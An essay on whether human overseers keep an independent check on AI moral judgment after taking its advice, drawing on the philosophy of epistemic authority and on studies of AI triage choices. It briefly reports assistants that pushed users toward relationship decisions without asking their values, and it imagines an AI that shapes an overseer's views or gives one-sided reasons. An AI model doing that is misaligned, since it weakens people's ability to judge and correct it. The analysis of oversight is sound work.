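# Whether understanding an AI's moral arguments restores an independent check

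## What is the problem with checking an AI by judgments it has influenced?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what an AI system does, judge whether it has acted well, and correct it when it has not. Tests can settle technical questions, such as whether a program crashes, but not moral ones, such as whether an AI gave a hospital fair advice about which patient to treat first. The overseer, the person who must decide whether an AI's conduct or values need correcting, has to answer those with her own moral judgment. But people also take moral advice from AI systems, and some of it changes their views. If an overseer learned from an AI what fairness requires, she may learn nothing about the AI by judging that it behaves fairly.

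A natural remedy is to evaluate the AI's moral arguments instead of taking its verdicts on trust. Whether that gives her back a judgment she can use to check the AI depends on what evaluating an argument changes and on where the arguments came from.

### Why the overseer's judgment has to be her own

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to think and behave, acknowledges that training may leave a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values, possibly without the model knowing. Even an honest model cannot report a flaw it doesn't know it has. Anthropic therefore wants people to keep enough control to notice and correct such errors. Anthropic also says that how much we trust a person or system usually depends on our insight into their intentions and abilities, which comes from direct checks, a track record, or both. A track record of moral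 advice itself depends on direct checks, because someone had to judge each earlier piece of advice good or bad before it could count for or against the AI.

An AI's moral judgments need checking because they can differ from people's. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 language models, in 19 configurations, short scenarios in which two patients need the same kidney and one of them has drunk heavily, smoked, used drugs or eaten badly. Models and people gave almost the same average rating of that patient's responsibility for the behavior (4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale), but they disagreed about who should get the kidney. Most people chose the less culpable patient, while the models mostly chose a lottery and judged it unfair to allocate by behavior. Letting the models reason at length did not bring them closer to the human choice and, if anything,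 pushed them further toward the lottery.

Those figures don't show that the people were right. Some people defend using a lottery, and a majority can be wrong about fairness. So the overseer has to work out which side has the better view, not just compare the AI with a poll. For that she needs a judgment that did not simply come from one of the sides.

Suppose an AI tells a reviewer that a lottery between patients is fair, she believes this because the AI said so, and a week later she reviews the AI's allocations and approves them. Had the AI told her that the less culpable patient should come first, she would have believed that and approved those allocations too. She would approve whether the AI was right or wrong, so her approval is not evidence of which it is. She was supposed to provide an independent check, meaning a judgment more likely to agree with the AI when the AI is right than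 when it is wrong. She can still provide one after contact with the AI, but her agreement has to depend on something besides the fact that the AI said so.

It is hard to measure how often people hand over their moral judgment in this way. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, looking in part for users who delegated moral judgments to it. In some conversations, the assistant called people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and prescribed what to do about the relationship without asking what the user valued. Severe cases were rare. Even the most common severe kind, which involved distorted beliefs about reality rather than values, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. These users were also not official overseers, and the researchers could mostly measure only the potential for distortion, since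 they could not tell from a transcript what a person values. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than the baseline rate to conversations the researchers flagged as moderate or severe. This matters for oversight because human feedback still plays a central part in training these models, and people approved more often where they may have been relying less on their own judgment.

### A scarce drug, and two ways of giving advice

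A hypothetical health agency has too little of a life-saving drug and asks an AI who should get it first. The AI answers that the young should. In one version of the case it gives only this answer, and in the other it adds three reasons: treating the young saves more years of life, older people have already had a fair share of life, and most people would choose this rule if they were choosing one to cover their whole lives. An agency official, the overseer, has to decide what to do about this shortage and whether the AI's moral judgment is good enough for the agency to rely on in the next one.

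The bare verdict is testimony, a statement offered for others to believe on the speaker's word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes learning from testimony as learning from a speaker's "say-so", and most of what anyone knows about history or science comes that way. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, uses "moral testimony" for testimony about moral matters and calls it "pure" when it comes without reasons. Someone who trusts pure moral testimony defers, which means her judgment rests only on the other person's. (Deference can also be partial, as when she gives the AI's word some weight alongside her own view.) Hills points out that nobody minds if you take a friend's word on whether animals can suffer, but many philosophers find it odd to take her word on whether you may eat them.

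Deference is sometimes sensible, even if it is odd. Hills uses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognizing it. He would do better to believe the women who tell him that a certain man is sexist, even when he cannot see their reasons. An official who knows she has a blind spot about old age might be in Peter's position.

When the AI gives its three reasons, it offers an argument, which is a set of claims (the premises) meant to support another claim (the conclusion). The official can now ask whether each premise is true and whether together they support the verdict. *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, by Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, illustrates the difference with two people deciding whether to go for a walk. Rahij notices that it is raining. He can tell Sonja, who will then know it if he is trustworthy, or he can point at the window,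 and she will turn around and see the rain herself. Giving only a verdict is like telling Sonja about the rain, while giving an argument is at least an attempt to point to it.

But the considerations the AI points to are pro tanto reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes a normative reason as one that favors an action or makes a case for it. A pro tanto reason does this but can be outweighed by other reasons. That the young would gain more years of life is a real reason to treat them first, even if the agency should do something else, all things considered. To decide what the agency should do, one also needs to know the reasons against treating the young first. The AI does not mention that people are of equal worth at any age, that society may owe older people for what they have contributed, or that a rule adopted for one drug could become a precedent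 for ranking patients by age elsewhere.

Both lists resemble the debate over rationing during the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Covid-19 and age discrimination*, Albertsen (2023) finds two main justifications for considering age. The first is to get the most benefit from scarce resources. The second is fairness, often in the form of the "fair innings" argument, which the philosopher John Harris stated in 1985. According to this argument, everyone should have an equal chance to reach a certain age, and the years beyond it are a bonus that may be given up when others need help to reach that age. Official bodies disagreed about this. In March 2020 the Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences listed an age above 85 as grounds for exclusion from intensive care under the worst scarcity, but by November it had changed the cut-off to depend on frailty as well. Belgian and German medical associations opposed rationing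 by age. According to *Systemising triage*, Spain's health ministry rejected fair innings as a violation of equal human dignity.

Ordinary people raise the missing considerations without prompting from an AI. In *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?*, Kuylen, Kim and colleagues (2021) held four two-hour workshops with 22 members of the public from south-east London on who should get treatment when there is not enough. The participants rejected fair innings at both the start and the end. They called it arbitrary and unfair and said that older people's lives matter too. Some mentioned what older people give to society. They also preferred saving the most lives to saving the most years of life, because "a life is a life". The views of 22 people do not refute the AI's verdict, and *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes a strong public preference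 for saving younger lives even when the length of future life is the same. But the workshops make it likely that an official who had discussed the question with other people would have met considerations that the AI's answer leaves out.

An AI could realistically give this verdict. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. When only age differed, the models generally favored the younger patient, as most people did. Their answers also varied much less than people's. About 17 percent of human answers departed from the most common choice for a pair, compared with between 0.2 and 6.2 percent of a model's answers over repeated runs. Models do not answer this firmly in every kind of case, as their preference for lotteries in the study of blameworthy behavior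 shows. When they do, an official who reads the answer cannot tell from it that thoughtful people disagree.

### Believing the conclusion and checking the AI

Even if the official is now justified in believing that the young should come first, her agreement with the AI may not show that its moral judgment is reliable.

If she has only the AI's verdict, but other people have carefully checked the AI's answers to questions of this kind and found its record excellent, she may well be justified in believing the verdict. Anthropic similarly says that we can properly depend on doctors and encyclopedias without verifying what they tell us, provided that they are reliable and our trust is sensitive to whether they are. But her agreement adds nothing to the AI's record. If the agency's director asked her for a second opinion on the AI and she replied that she had come to the same conclusion, she would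 only be repeating the AI's opinion.

The two questions also have to be answered separately when the official reasons for herself. Landes and colleagues imagine a biologist, Sonja, who has a running joke with Rahij in which each tells the other that the statistics in the latest paper are a mess. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she realizes that she did make a mistake. She knows this through her own competence. It would be strange to conclude that Rahij is a good judge of her statistics, because he would have made the joke whatever was in the draft. Similarly, an AI's three reasons may lead the official to a well-founded belief about the drug while leaving it open whether the AI produces such reasons only when they support the right answer.

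A correct verdict can also rest on values that would give a bad one in the next case. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) built AI advisers that could share a person's decision, the person's reasons, or both. For a parent torn between a promotion and time with the children, one adviser recommends family time because being present is how you care for them, and another recommends it because turning this job down keeps you free for a bigger offer later. A parent who looks only at the recommendation cannot tell these advisers apart, though they would disagree when the bigger offer came. When the 121 participants chose whom to ask for advice, they most often picked the adviser that reasoned from their values but reached the opposite decision (40 percent of choices). In the drug case, asking for reasons helps the official in the same way, but only up to a point,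 since the reasons an AI gives may not be the ones that produced its verdict.

The hopeful answer is that a good argument is good whoever gives it. Landes and colleagues explain that when you defer to an expert, your knowledge depends on him, so if his degree turns out to be fake, you have reason to doubt everything you took from him. That discovery doesn't undermine what you have come to understand for yourself. You can gain such understanding from someone who is insincere or doesn't know what he is talking about, and so from an AI without first settling whether it is sincere or expert.

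The three reasons give the official chances to catch a bad argument that the bare verdict did not. She can look up whether younger patients gain more years from this drug. She can notice that fair innings, in the version Harris defended, gives equal priority to everyone below the threshold, which he put at 70, so it gives no reason to treat a 20-year-old before a 60-year-old. She can ask whether the appeal to what people would choose is a separate reason, since the usual argument for choosing the younger patient is that they have more years to gain, and she has already counted those years.

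The AI chose which arguments to give. The official could carefully examine its three reasons and find them all sound, and the verdict could still be wrong because equal worth, past contributions and the danger of the precedent together outweigh them. An AI that had weighed all six considerations well and favored the young might give her these three reasons, but so might an AI with a settled bias against the old. The biased AI would not need to lie or even intend to hide anything, since anyone who asks it to justify an answer is asking for the points in that answer's favor. And if earlier conversations with the AI had shaped what the official finds plausible, she would be less likely to think of the other three considerations herself.

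## What can an overseer still check after taking a verdict on trust?

Suppose the agency official takes the AI's bare verdict on trust and gives the scarce drug to the young first. She probably had views about age and fairness before she asked. If the AI is wrong, those views give her the best chance of noticing, so it matters whether she sets them aside when she defers. Philosophers have debated this mostly with doctors, scientists and flight instructors as the authorities. Some think an authority's word should replace your own reasons, while others think you should weigh it alongside them.

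### Letting an authority's word replace your own reasons

Philosophers call this replacement "preemption", an idea from Joseph Raz's work on law and politics. According to McMyler's *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (2014), Raz thought that a law or an order should both reflect the reasons that apply to you and take their place. A driver stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing the law against her hurry or the price of a ticket. For Raz, such obedience is normally justified if you will comply better with the reasons you already have by following the authority than by working out for yourself what they require.

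The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended this account from action to belief in a 2012 book. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) sets out her thesis that an authority's belief gives you a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces your other reasons on the question. You should treat someone as an authority when you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by trying to figure it out yourself. You still have your old reasons. The official, for example, would still remember that people are of equal worth at any age, but she would not use that thought to decide whether the AI was right.

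A traffic law can create a duty to drive on the left where nobody had one before. Keren points out in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* that testimony can't do this, because if the speaker has no good reason for what she says, her word gives you only a misleading reason to believe it. The agency's director can make "the young first" the rule by ordering it, but the AI's endorsement can't make that rule fair.

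### The track-record argument in numbers

Raz's main argument for preemption concerns someone who is deciding whether to sell some shares and has an adviser who makes fewer mistakes than he does. If he makes up his own mind first and then gives her opinion some extra weight, he will still overrule her now and then, and in those cases he will make mistakes at his own higher rate. He can match her performance only by letting her judgment replace his own.

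Zagzebski also describes an experiment in which a light flashes green 75 percent of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75 percent of the time. People tend to guess green on about three-quarters of the trials, so they are right only about 62.5 percent of the time if their guesses are independent of the flashes.

To see how the argument applies to the official, imagine 1,000 moral questions with two possible answers each. The AI is right on 90 percent of them and the official on 70 percent, and their errors are independent, meaning that she is no more likely to go wrong on the questions the AI gets wrong than on the others. Their answers would then fall out like this:

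| | Official right | Official wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 630 | 270 |
| **AI wrong** | 70 | 30 |

The official and the AI disagree on 340 questions, and the AI is right on 270 of those, or about 79 percent. If the official always follows the AI, she gets 900 answers right. If she overrules it in half of their disagreements, with no clue about who is right, she gets 800. Raz's argument therefore works on these assumptions, because if she knows only that they disagree, she should follow the AI.

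Always deferring gives her the best single answer to each question, but the table shows that she also loses a way to find the AI's mistakes. When she and the AI agree, as they do on 660 questions, they are right about 95 percent of the time. If she stopped using her own reasons, she could be only 90 percent confident in each answer, because she couldn't tell which ones she would have agreed with. The 340 disagreements contain 70 of the AI's 100 mistakes, so if she sent just those cases to a review panel, the panel would see most of the AI's errors while looking at about a third of its answers.

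Keren makes a related objection to Zagzebski. The shareholder can only sell or not sell, but someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgment. If the official believed an answer only when she and the AI agreed, she would hold 30 false beliefs instead of 100, but she would also miss 270 true ones. Whether that is better depends on how much worse it is to be wrong than to have no opinion. The agency can't suspend judgment about the drug for long, because patients are waiting, but it can suspend judgment about whether to rely on the AI next time.

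The table assumes that the errors are independent, which they won't be if the official learned her moral views from the AI. It is also unclear how anyone could establish the 90 percent figure. Forecasters can compare their predictions with the weather, but the philosopher Sarah McGrath, quoted in Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, argues that we have no such independent check for moral expertise. The track-record argument therefore assumes something the overseer was supposed to find out.

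It also isn't enough for the AI to be better than the overseer. Keren imagines a man named Al, who is hopeless on some subject and knows that Sue, a second-year student, is slightly less hopeless. Al doesn't become justified in believing what Sue says just because his other options are worse.

### Keeping the reasons that agree with the verdict

Katherine Dormandy accepts that you should side with an authority when you disagree, but she sees no point in discarding your own reasons when you agree. According to Jäger, she argues that the authority's belief and a separate reason of your own together make a conclusion more probable than the authority's belief alone. In the table, the probability is 95 percent with both and 90 percent with only the authority's belief.

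Defenders of preemption reply that this counts the same evidence twice, since the expert has probably considered your reason already. Jäger doubts this is a real problem. If you learn that the expert also relies on your reason, you learn something new, which is that a better judge finds it convincing. You also still have your own reason if you later discover that the expert was a fraud.

Dormandy treats reasons against the authority's view differently from reasons for it. On her "proper-basing" view, you base your belief on everything that supports it, including the authority's word. Reasons against it have no force as long as the speaker really is an authority, because you can assume that the authority has already taken them into account. An official who already favored the young because they have more years to gain would keep that reason, and she could still hold her belief if the AI turned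 out to be unreliable.

But she would have trouble discovering that it was. She would need an objection, such as the equal worth of older patients, and the AI's verdict has left her objections with no weight. If she thinks an objection still has some force, then on Dormandy's view the AI is not a full authority for her, and a weaker form of deference is appropriate. So whether she should set her objections aside depends on whether she was right to treat the AI as a moral authority.

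In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger proposes an alternative to the "Hobbesian" authority, whose belief replaces your reasons. His "Socratic" authority helps you see where your reasons belong among all the reasons for and against a view. Plato's Socrates often claimed not to know the answer himself. Similarly, a good teacher wants pupils to see where they went wrong and where they were right, rather than drop their own reasons and adopt hers.

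An official with a Socratic adviser would keep all her reasons, including those against the verdict, and might gain new ones. She would lose something only if the adviser got their relative weight wrong. An AI biased against old people could persuade her that equal worth matters only for breaking ties, without changing her belief in it. She would still have the objection, but it would no longer prompt her to recheck the verdict. Jäger's account at least allows that she could gain moral understanding from such an exchange.

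### Reasons the official still has but may not use

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend preemption without relying on Zagzebski's version of the track-record argument. They compare hearing an expert's judgment to learning that the lighting is misleading. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann describes Fred, who sees some widgets that look red. A trustworthy colleague then tells him that a red light is shining on them. The widgets still look red to Fred, but he can no longer use this as evidence that they are red, and looking again won't help.

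Constantin and Grundmann think that an expert's judgment does the same to a layperson's own reasons on the subject, because the expert has most likely considered those reasons and is better at weighing them. Hexsel defends their view step by step in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*. Suppose an expert is 80 percent confident of something. If you also give your own evidence even a little weight, you will end up at a different figure, say 78 percent. But you have good reason to think the expert's figure reflects the evidence better than yours, so it would be irrational to prefer your own.

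This version leaves the layperson more reasons to use than Zagzebski's does, because it rules out only those that belong to the expert's subject. Grundmann also names exceptions. You may use a reason you have grounds to think the expert missed, and you needn't defer if you have grounds to think the evidence allows more than one rational answer. You can also reject what an expert says because most other experts disagree, because it contradicts itself, or because it conflicts with another discipline.

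Even agreement among laypeople can outweigh an expert's judgment. Grundmann gives the example of an expert in mental arithmetic who is right 90 percent of the time and 1,000 laypeople, each right slightly more than half the time, who all independently reach the same answer, which differs from the expert's. He says their agreement outweighs the expert's answer. If each layperson is right 51 percent of the time and there are only two possible answers, 55 would be enough. But they have to reach their answers separately. The Londoners who rejected the fair innings argument in the workshops of Kuylen and colleagues had discussed it together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of separate judgments would be.

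The official could still notice that the AI favors the young in one answer and calls age irrelevant in another, that it has the survival figures wrong, or that most medical ethicists reject its rule. But she could not reject the verdict because it seems to her to neglect the equal worth of older people, unless she had grounds to think the AI had not considered this.

An authority may not have considered the reasons of the person who defers to it, as in Jäger's story about the philosopher Józef Bocheński. As a trainee pilot, Bocheński carefully calculated that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, said that 5,500 feet was enough and told him to take another route, without explaining why. Bocheński obeyed, but the story suggests that his reasons were good and that the instructor had not considered them. An AI trained on a huge amount of text has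 surely encountered the idea that people are of equal worth, so the official could rarely say that it had never come across her objection. It is more likely that the AI considered equal worth but gave it too little weight, and Grundmann's exception for overlooked reasons doesn't cover that mistake.

Hexsel's exception for questions with more than one rational answer may help the official more. During the pandemic, official bodies considered much the same arguments but disagreed about age, which is some reason to think that reasonable people can differ about it. If they can, the AI's verdict does not cancel the official's own reasons. Hexsel also limits preemption to experts who have a substantial number of true beliefs in their field. He doubts that most philosophers meet this standard, and he says laypeople should not form their philosophical views simply by deferring to them. An overseer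 could accept his version of preemption and still think it doesn't apply to an AI's moral verdicts.

Grundmann applies his view to morality and accepts an uncomfortable result. Suppose a trusted pastor tells his community that women are morally inferior to men. Members who know that other moral experts disagree can reject this. But if the community is so isolated that nobody has heard of any other experts, Grundmann concedes that its members should believe the pastor, since a rational belief can still be false. An agency whose staff, outside ethicists and critics all took their moral views from one AI would be in a similar position, because any other opinion it asked for would also come from the AI.

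Grundmann also thinks that people can learn from experts to whom they defer. They accept the expert's answers while practicing their own reasoning, without relying on its results, and become experts once they regularly reach the same answers. This seems a sensible way to learn arithmetic from a good teacher, but it has an obvious flaw as training for an overseer. If the AI undervalues old people, she will consider herself competent once she has learned to undervalue them too.

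### Weighing the verdict with everything else

Jennifer Lackey rejects preemption altogether. She thinks we should treat experts as advisers, as jurors do when they hear expert witnesses from both sides before reaching a verdict on all the evidence. On this "total evidence" view, an expert's word may count heavily, but you can always weigh it against what else you know. The official can still use all her own reasons, including those the AI has considered and dismissed.

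Zagzebski imagined a doctor who tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life, and argued that you can then stop treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that the advice can seem absurd to you only if you compare it with other things you know, which preemption forbids.

Grundmann agrees with her that Zagzebski's answer fails, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that advice can still feel absurd after you have lost the right to reject it on that basis, just as an illusion persists after someone has explained it to you. Relativity theory struck many people as absurd, and it was right. He thinks the patient may still refuse the pills, but only because she would have heard of such prescriptions if other doctors gave them. This may be the most important disagreement in the debate for an overseer, because an AI's moral error might first appear as a conclusion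 that seems plainly wrong, and on Grundmann's view the overseer would need another reason to reject it.

Lackey also argues that you would be right more often if you followed the authority except when you are certain it is wrong than if you always followed it. Suppose the official is certain that the AI is wrong in 40 of their 340 disagreements, and she is right in 30 of those. If she overrules it only in those 40 cases, her total rises from 900 correct answers to 920. If she is right in only 10 of them, her total falls to 880. Hexsel, following Grundmann, replies that laypeople are often certain and wrong, sometimes because they know so little about the subject. Lackey's policy helps only if the official is right more than half the time when she is certain the AI is wrong, and neither side can settle by argument whether she is. She would need a record of how often she has been right when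 certain, which is hard to get when there are no agreed answers to check against.

Lackey also objects that if you rely on an authority's word alone, you have no need to look for evidence, listen to opponents or think the question through. If you then stop trusting the authority, you may have little basis for your own judgment. An agency that followed an AI's advice on rationing a drug for years and then found evidence of bias might have nobody left who had thought seriously about how to ration it.

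Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021) discusses experts who abuse their position. One of her examples, as Hexsel describes it, is a gynecologist who used his medical expertise to sexually assault thousands of patients over 30 years. Suppose a patient objects and the doctor tells her that the procedure is standard. That is a question about gynecology, on which he is an authority, so preemption seems to require her to believe him and set aside her own reasons for thinking that something is wrong. Lackey intends this as an objection to the newer versions of preemption as well as to Zagzebski's.

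Hexsel makes two replies. First, his version of preemption applies only when you have found out what the expert believes, and a lying doctor doesn't believe what he says. Second, the patient needs no medical knowledge to see that the doctor would call the procedure standard whether or not he was assaulting her. His saying so is therefore no evidence that he isn't assaulting her, and she is free to use her own evidence.

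The second reply is useful to someone overseeing an AI. An AI biased against old people would probably say its allocations were fair if asked, and so would an unbiased one. The official can therefore ignore that assurance and judge the allocations herself. But the reply works only where a good adviser and a bad one would give the same answer. They might well differ on who should get the drug, so the official can't dismiss the verdict itself this way. Hexsel's other reply helps her even less. It depends on the expert lying, and an overseer also has to worry about an AI that sincerely gives the wrong answer because its values are mistaken.

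### Deferring to an AI that one is supposed to oversee

Keren rejects Zagzebski's argument for preemption but defends preemption itself as part of trusting someone. He says you trust a babysitter only if you think her trustworthiness is a reason not to install cameras around the house. Similarly, you trust a speaker only if you think you have reason not to check everything she says against your other evidence. If he is right, trusting an AI's moral verdict conflicts directly with overseeing the AI on the same question, because oversight is a precaution. Jäger answers that trust comes in degrees, and that you can take fewer precautions without giving them all up. For example, a parent who trusts the babysitter may still phone home once in the evening.

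Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, brings this debate to AI systems and sides with total evidence. He thinks that some systems could count as authorities because they are reliably better than people in a particular field, but that the usual objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an AI:

- Users may assume that such a successful system has already considered their reasons.
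- An AI can influence what people see and believe without showing the hesitation or incoherence that might warn them about a human expert.
- A system that gives no reasons asks people to abandon theirs and get nothing in return. (This fits a program that reads scans better than a chatbot, which will give reasons to anyone who asks.)

Lange proposes that people defer to an AI authority by default but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations: the question lies outside the system's validated field, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. The official would therefore have to keep watching for these situations. Lange sees this as an argument for human oversight based on getting things right as well as on accountability.

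He also expects it to slow the loss of skill that comes from always deferring. In the earlier example, if lack of practice reduced the official's accuracy from 70 percent to 50, the AI would be right 90 percent of the time whether or not she agreed with it, so her opinion would no longer help identify its mistakes.

In practice, though, Lange's rule is closer to Constantin and Grundmann's view than the name "total evidence" suggests. He says an AI's output should join your own reasons instead of replacing them, but you still defer unless one of the four situations arises. Finding that the AI considered a reason and undervalued it isn't enough by itself. The official who thinks the AI has given too little weight to equal worth would have to find a pattern of such mistakes, or another authority who agreed with her, whereas on Lackey's view she could count the objection straight away.

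Lange thinks few current AI systems qualify for deference. His best candidates are narrow medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation. Later tests can show whether such a system found a real tumor, but no such test exists for the claim that the young should come first. An agency that applied his rule strictly might conclude that moral questions always lie outside the AI's validated field, so the official should not defer to it on them.

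## What does understanding an argument add to accepting its conclusion?

Even if the official shouldn't defer to the AI about the drug, she can still read its argument and judge it for herself. In the best case, it then no longer matters that the argument came from an AI. Suppose the AI tells her that 600 doses will treat 200 patients, because each patient needs three. Once she has done the division herself, learning that the AI gets most of its sums wrong would give her no reason to change her mind about this one. People who want to check an AI by evaluating its arguments hope that moral arguments can work the same way.

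Probability theory makes the idea more precise. One piece of evidence "screens off" another when, once you have the first, the second tells you nothing more. If you can read a thermometer yourself, a colleague's report of what it reads adds nothing to what you know about the temperature. Arguments and experts may be related in the same way. True claims tend to have good arguments in their favor, and experts come to believe the claims because they know the arguments. If T is the claim, A the argument and E the expert's belief, then:

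P(T | A, E) = P(T | A)

An expert's credentials matter a great deal to someone who has heard only her conclusion, but according to this equation, they stop mattering once that person has the whole argument.

But the equation holds only if A includes everything that led the expert to her belief and the listener can judge it as well as she can. An expert is more likely than a layperson to know of evidence against a claim, even after the layperson has heard the evidence she relied on. She may judge how strong a step in the argument is by an intuition that took her thirty years to acquire. People also often give only some of the arguments that convinced them.

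Suppose the AI's three reasons leave the official 60 percent confident that the young should come first, because she suspects she has missed some considerations. She knows that the AI has weighed those too. If it is a good judge, it might favor the young 90 percent of the time when that is right and 10 percent of the time when it is wrong. Its verdict should then raise her confidence to about 93 percent. If it would favor the young whatever the other considerations were, she should stay at 60 percent. So the AI's authority still matters after she has heard its argument, and how much it matters depends on whether its moral judgment is good, which is what she wanted to find out.

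The equation doesn't prove that arguments always make authority irrelevant, either. Swapping A and E gives P(T | A, E) = P(T | E), which would be true of an expert who had already considered the argument and weighed it perfectly. Constantin and Grundmann assume something close to this when they say that an expert's judgment cancels a layperson's own reasons. Both equations are consistent with probability theory, and which one fits depends on how much of the argument the listener has heard, how well she can judge it and how good the expert is. The original equation clearly fits the division example, but it isn't obvious that either equation fits the drug example.

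### Six abilities

On the account of moral understanding that Hills defends, someone who understands why a moral claim is true believes the claim, believes the reason for it and has six abilities. Suppose for now that the AI is right and that the young should come first because they would gain more years of life. An official who understood this could do the following:

1. **Follow someone else's explanation.** When the AI points out that a 20-year-old might gain 60 years and a 75-year-old ten, she sees why this favors the 20-year-old.
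2. **Explain it in her own words.** She can tell a woman why her elderly father has to wait, without reading from the AI's answer.
3. **Draw the conclusion from the reason.** If she had only the survival figures, she would work out that the young should probably come first.
4. **Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason.** If a second drug gave older patients ten more years and younger patients only one, she would conclude that the old should get that drug first.
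5. **Give the reason when she has only the conclusion.** If a colleague asks why the young come first, she mentions the years they would gain and not, say, how much they earn.
6. **Give the reason in a similar case.** If she hears that the old should get the second drug first, she can say that they gain more years from it.

An official who had only memorized the AI's explanation could repeat it to her colleague, but she might well go wrong about the second drug, because she learned that the young come first. She lacks what Grimm, in *Understanding and Transparency*, describes as a grasp of what depends on what. When a customer's knee hits a coffee-shop table and a cup spills, someone who understands the spill knows that it depended on the knee and not on the music, and can tell what would have happened if the knee had missed. Grimm thinks that a person who merely accepts an expert's account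 of such connections doesn't yet understand them.

These abilities let the official run a test that she couldn't run with only a verdict. Before she asks the AI about the second drug, she can predict that it will favor the old. If it favors the young again, years of life can't be its only reason, and may not be its reason at all. An AI with a general bias against old people might fail this test, but an AI that does base its verdicts on years of life, and gives too little weight to equal worth, would pass every time. The official could also have all six abilities without having thought about the reasons on the other side.

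### First-hand knowledge

In a later paper, Hills distinguishes two ways of teaching someone about morality. "Transmission" is ordinary learning from testimony and gives second-hand knowledge, whereas "propagation" gives first-hand knowledge. An official who believes the verdict because the AI gave it has learned by transmission, while one who uses the AI's argument to work out the answer has learned by propagation. Hills thinks that testimony usually can't pass on moral understanding because understanding consists of abilities, which people acquire by practice. Swimming is similarly hard to learn from an explanation.

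Landes and colleagues draw much the same contrast between learning from an authority and learning by "inspiration", and they add that the wording doesn't determine which is happening. A pointed question, such as whether you are sure you want the steak and not the vegan pizza, can be a disguised instruction, while a flat assertion can inspire, provided the user treats it as something to think about. So an agency that requires its AI to give reasons can't assume that anyone is evaluating them, since an official can take reasons on trust just as easily as a verdict.

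The source also affects what people think about. Landes and colleagues return to their biologist, Sonja, who has unknowingly made a statistical error. When her colleague Rahij jokingly asks whether she ran the right tests, she laughs and forgets about it. Later Billy, who has extensive training in statistics, asks the same question, and she has good reason to check. Whatever she finds, she will know it from her own work, but she looked only because it was Billy who asked. If the official respects the AI, she will similarly reconsider the beliefs it questions and leave the others alone.

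Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding can come from an unreliable source. Grimm discusses a case from Jonathan Kvanvig in which someone who wants to deceive you makes up a story about how a disease progresses through the body, and the story happens to be accurate. Kvanvig held that you could come to understand the disease this way. Duncan Pritchard found that implausible, and Grimm agrees with him that understanding needs a reliable connection between what you grasp and how things are.

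This seems to conflict with the claim by Landes and colleagues that you can learn from an insincere or ignorant speaker. But when Rahij's joke led Sonja to find a real mistake, her own competence was the reliable connection, whereas the person who believed the story about the disease checked nothing. If Grimm is right, the AI's reliability stops mattering only for the parts of its argument that the official can test independently.

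### Which premises the official can judge

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He calls a statement "esoteric" when it belongs to the experts' field and the layperson can't tell from her own knowledge whether it is true. "Exoteric" statements lie outside the field, and she may be able to judge them. Some esoteric statements use terms she doesn't know, but she can understand others fully and still be unable to assess them.

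The AI's first reason, that treating the young saves more years of life, is of this last kind. The official knows what it means, but whether it is true depends on how the drug works in patients of different ages. If she asks the AI for the figures instead of looking them up, she relies on its word for this premise, however carefully she thinks about the rest of the argument.

The second reason is that older people have already had a fair share of life. Nobody needs an expert to know that a 75-year-old has lived longer than a 20-year-old. She can also consider, without special training, the moral questions of whether there is such a thing as a fair share and whether having had it weakens a person's claim to treatment. Members of the public did this in the London workshops.

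The third reason, that most people would choose this rule if they were choosing one for their whole lives, is partly a prediction, although it sounds like a moral principle. The official can imagine making the choice, but she would learn only what she herself would choose. To find out what most people would choose, she would need a survey or the AI's report of one. She would also have to decide whether a choice nobody has made should determine who gets the drug.

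In this argument, the official is better placed to judge the moral premises than the factual ones. But someone with a blind spot about old age, like the one Peter had about sexism, might find a bad premise about fair shares obviously true.

She also has to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion. Goldman thinks laypeople are usually badly placed to do this, partly because they don't know most of the "defeaters", the considerations that would undermine the argument. Unlike a mathematical proof, a list of pro tanto reasons like the AI's doesn't contain everything you need to tell whether the conclusion follows.

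### Trusting a good performance

In Goldman's terms, a hearer has "direct argumentative justification" for a conclusion when she believes it because she is justified in believing the premises and in thinking that they strongly support it. In "indirect argumentative justification", she instead infers from the way someone argues that they are probably an expert, and so probably right.

In Goldman's example, a layperson watches two experts debate a question she can't assess. One expert answers every point the other raises, and the other never responds to those answers. She can reasonably take this as some evidence that the first expert knows more, even though she can't tell whether the answers were good. Goldman is more cautious about treating quick, smooth replies as evidence. They may suggest that an expert has already thought about the objections, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses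 also give them.

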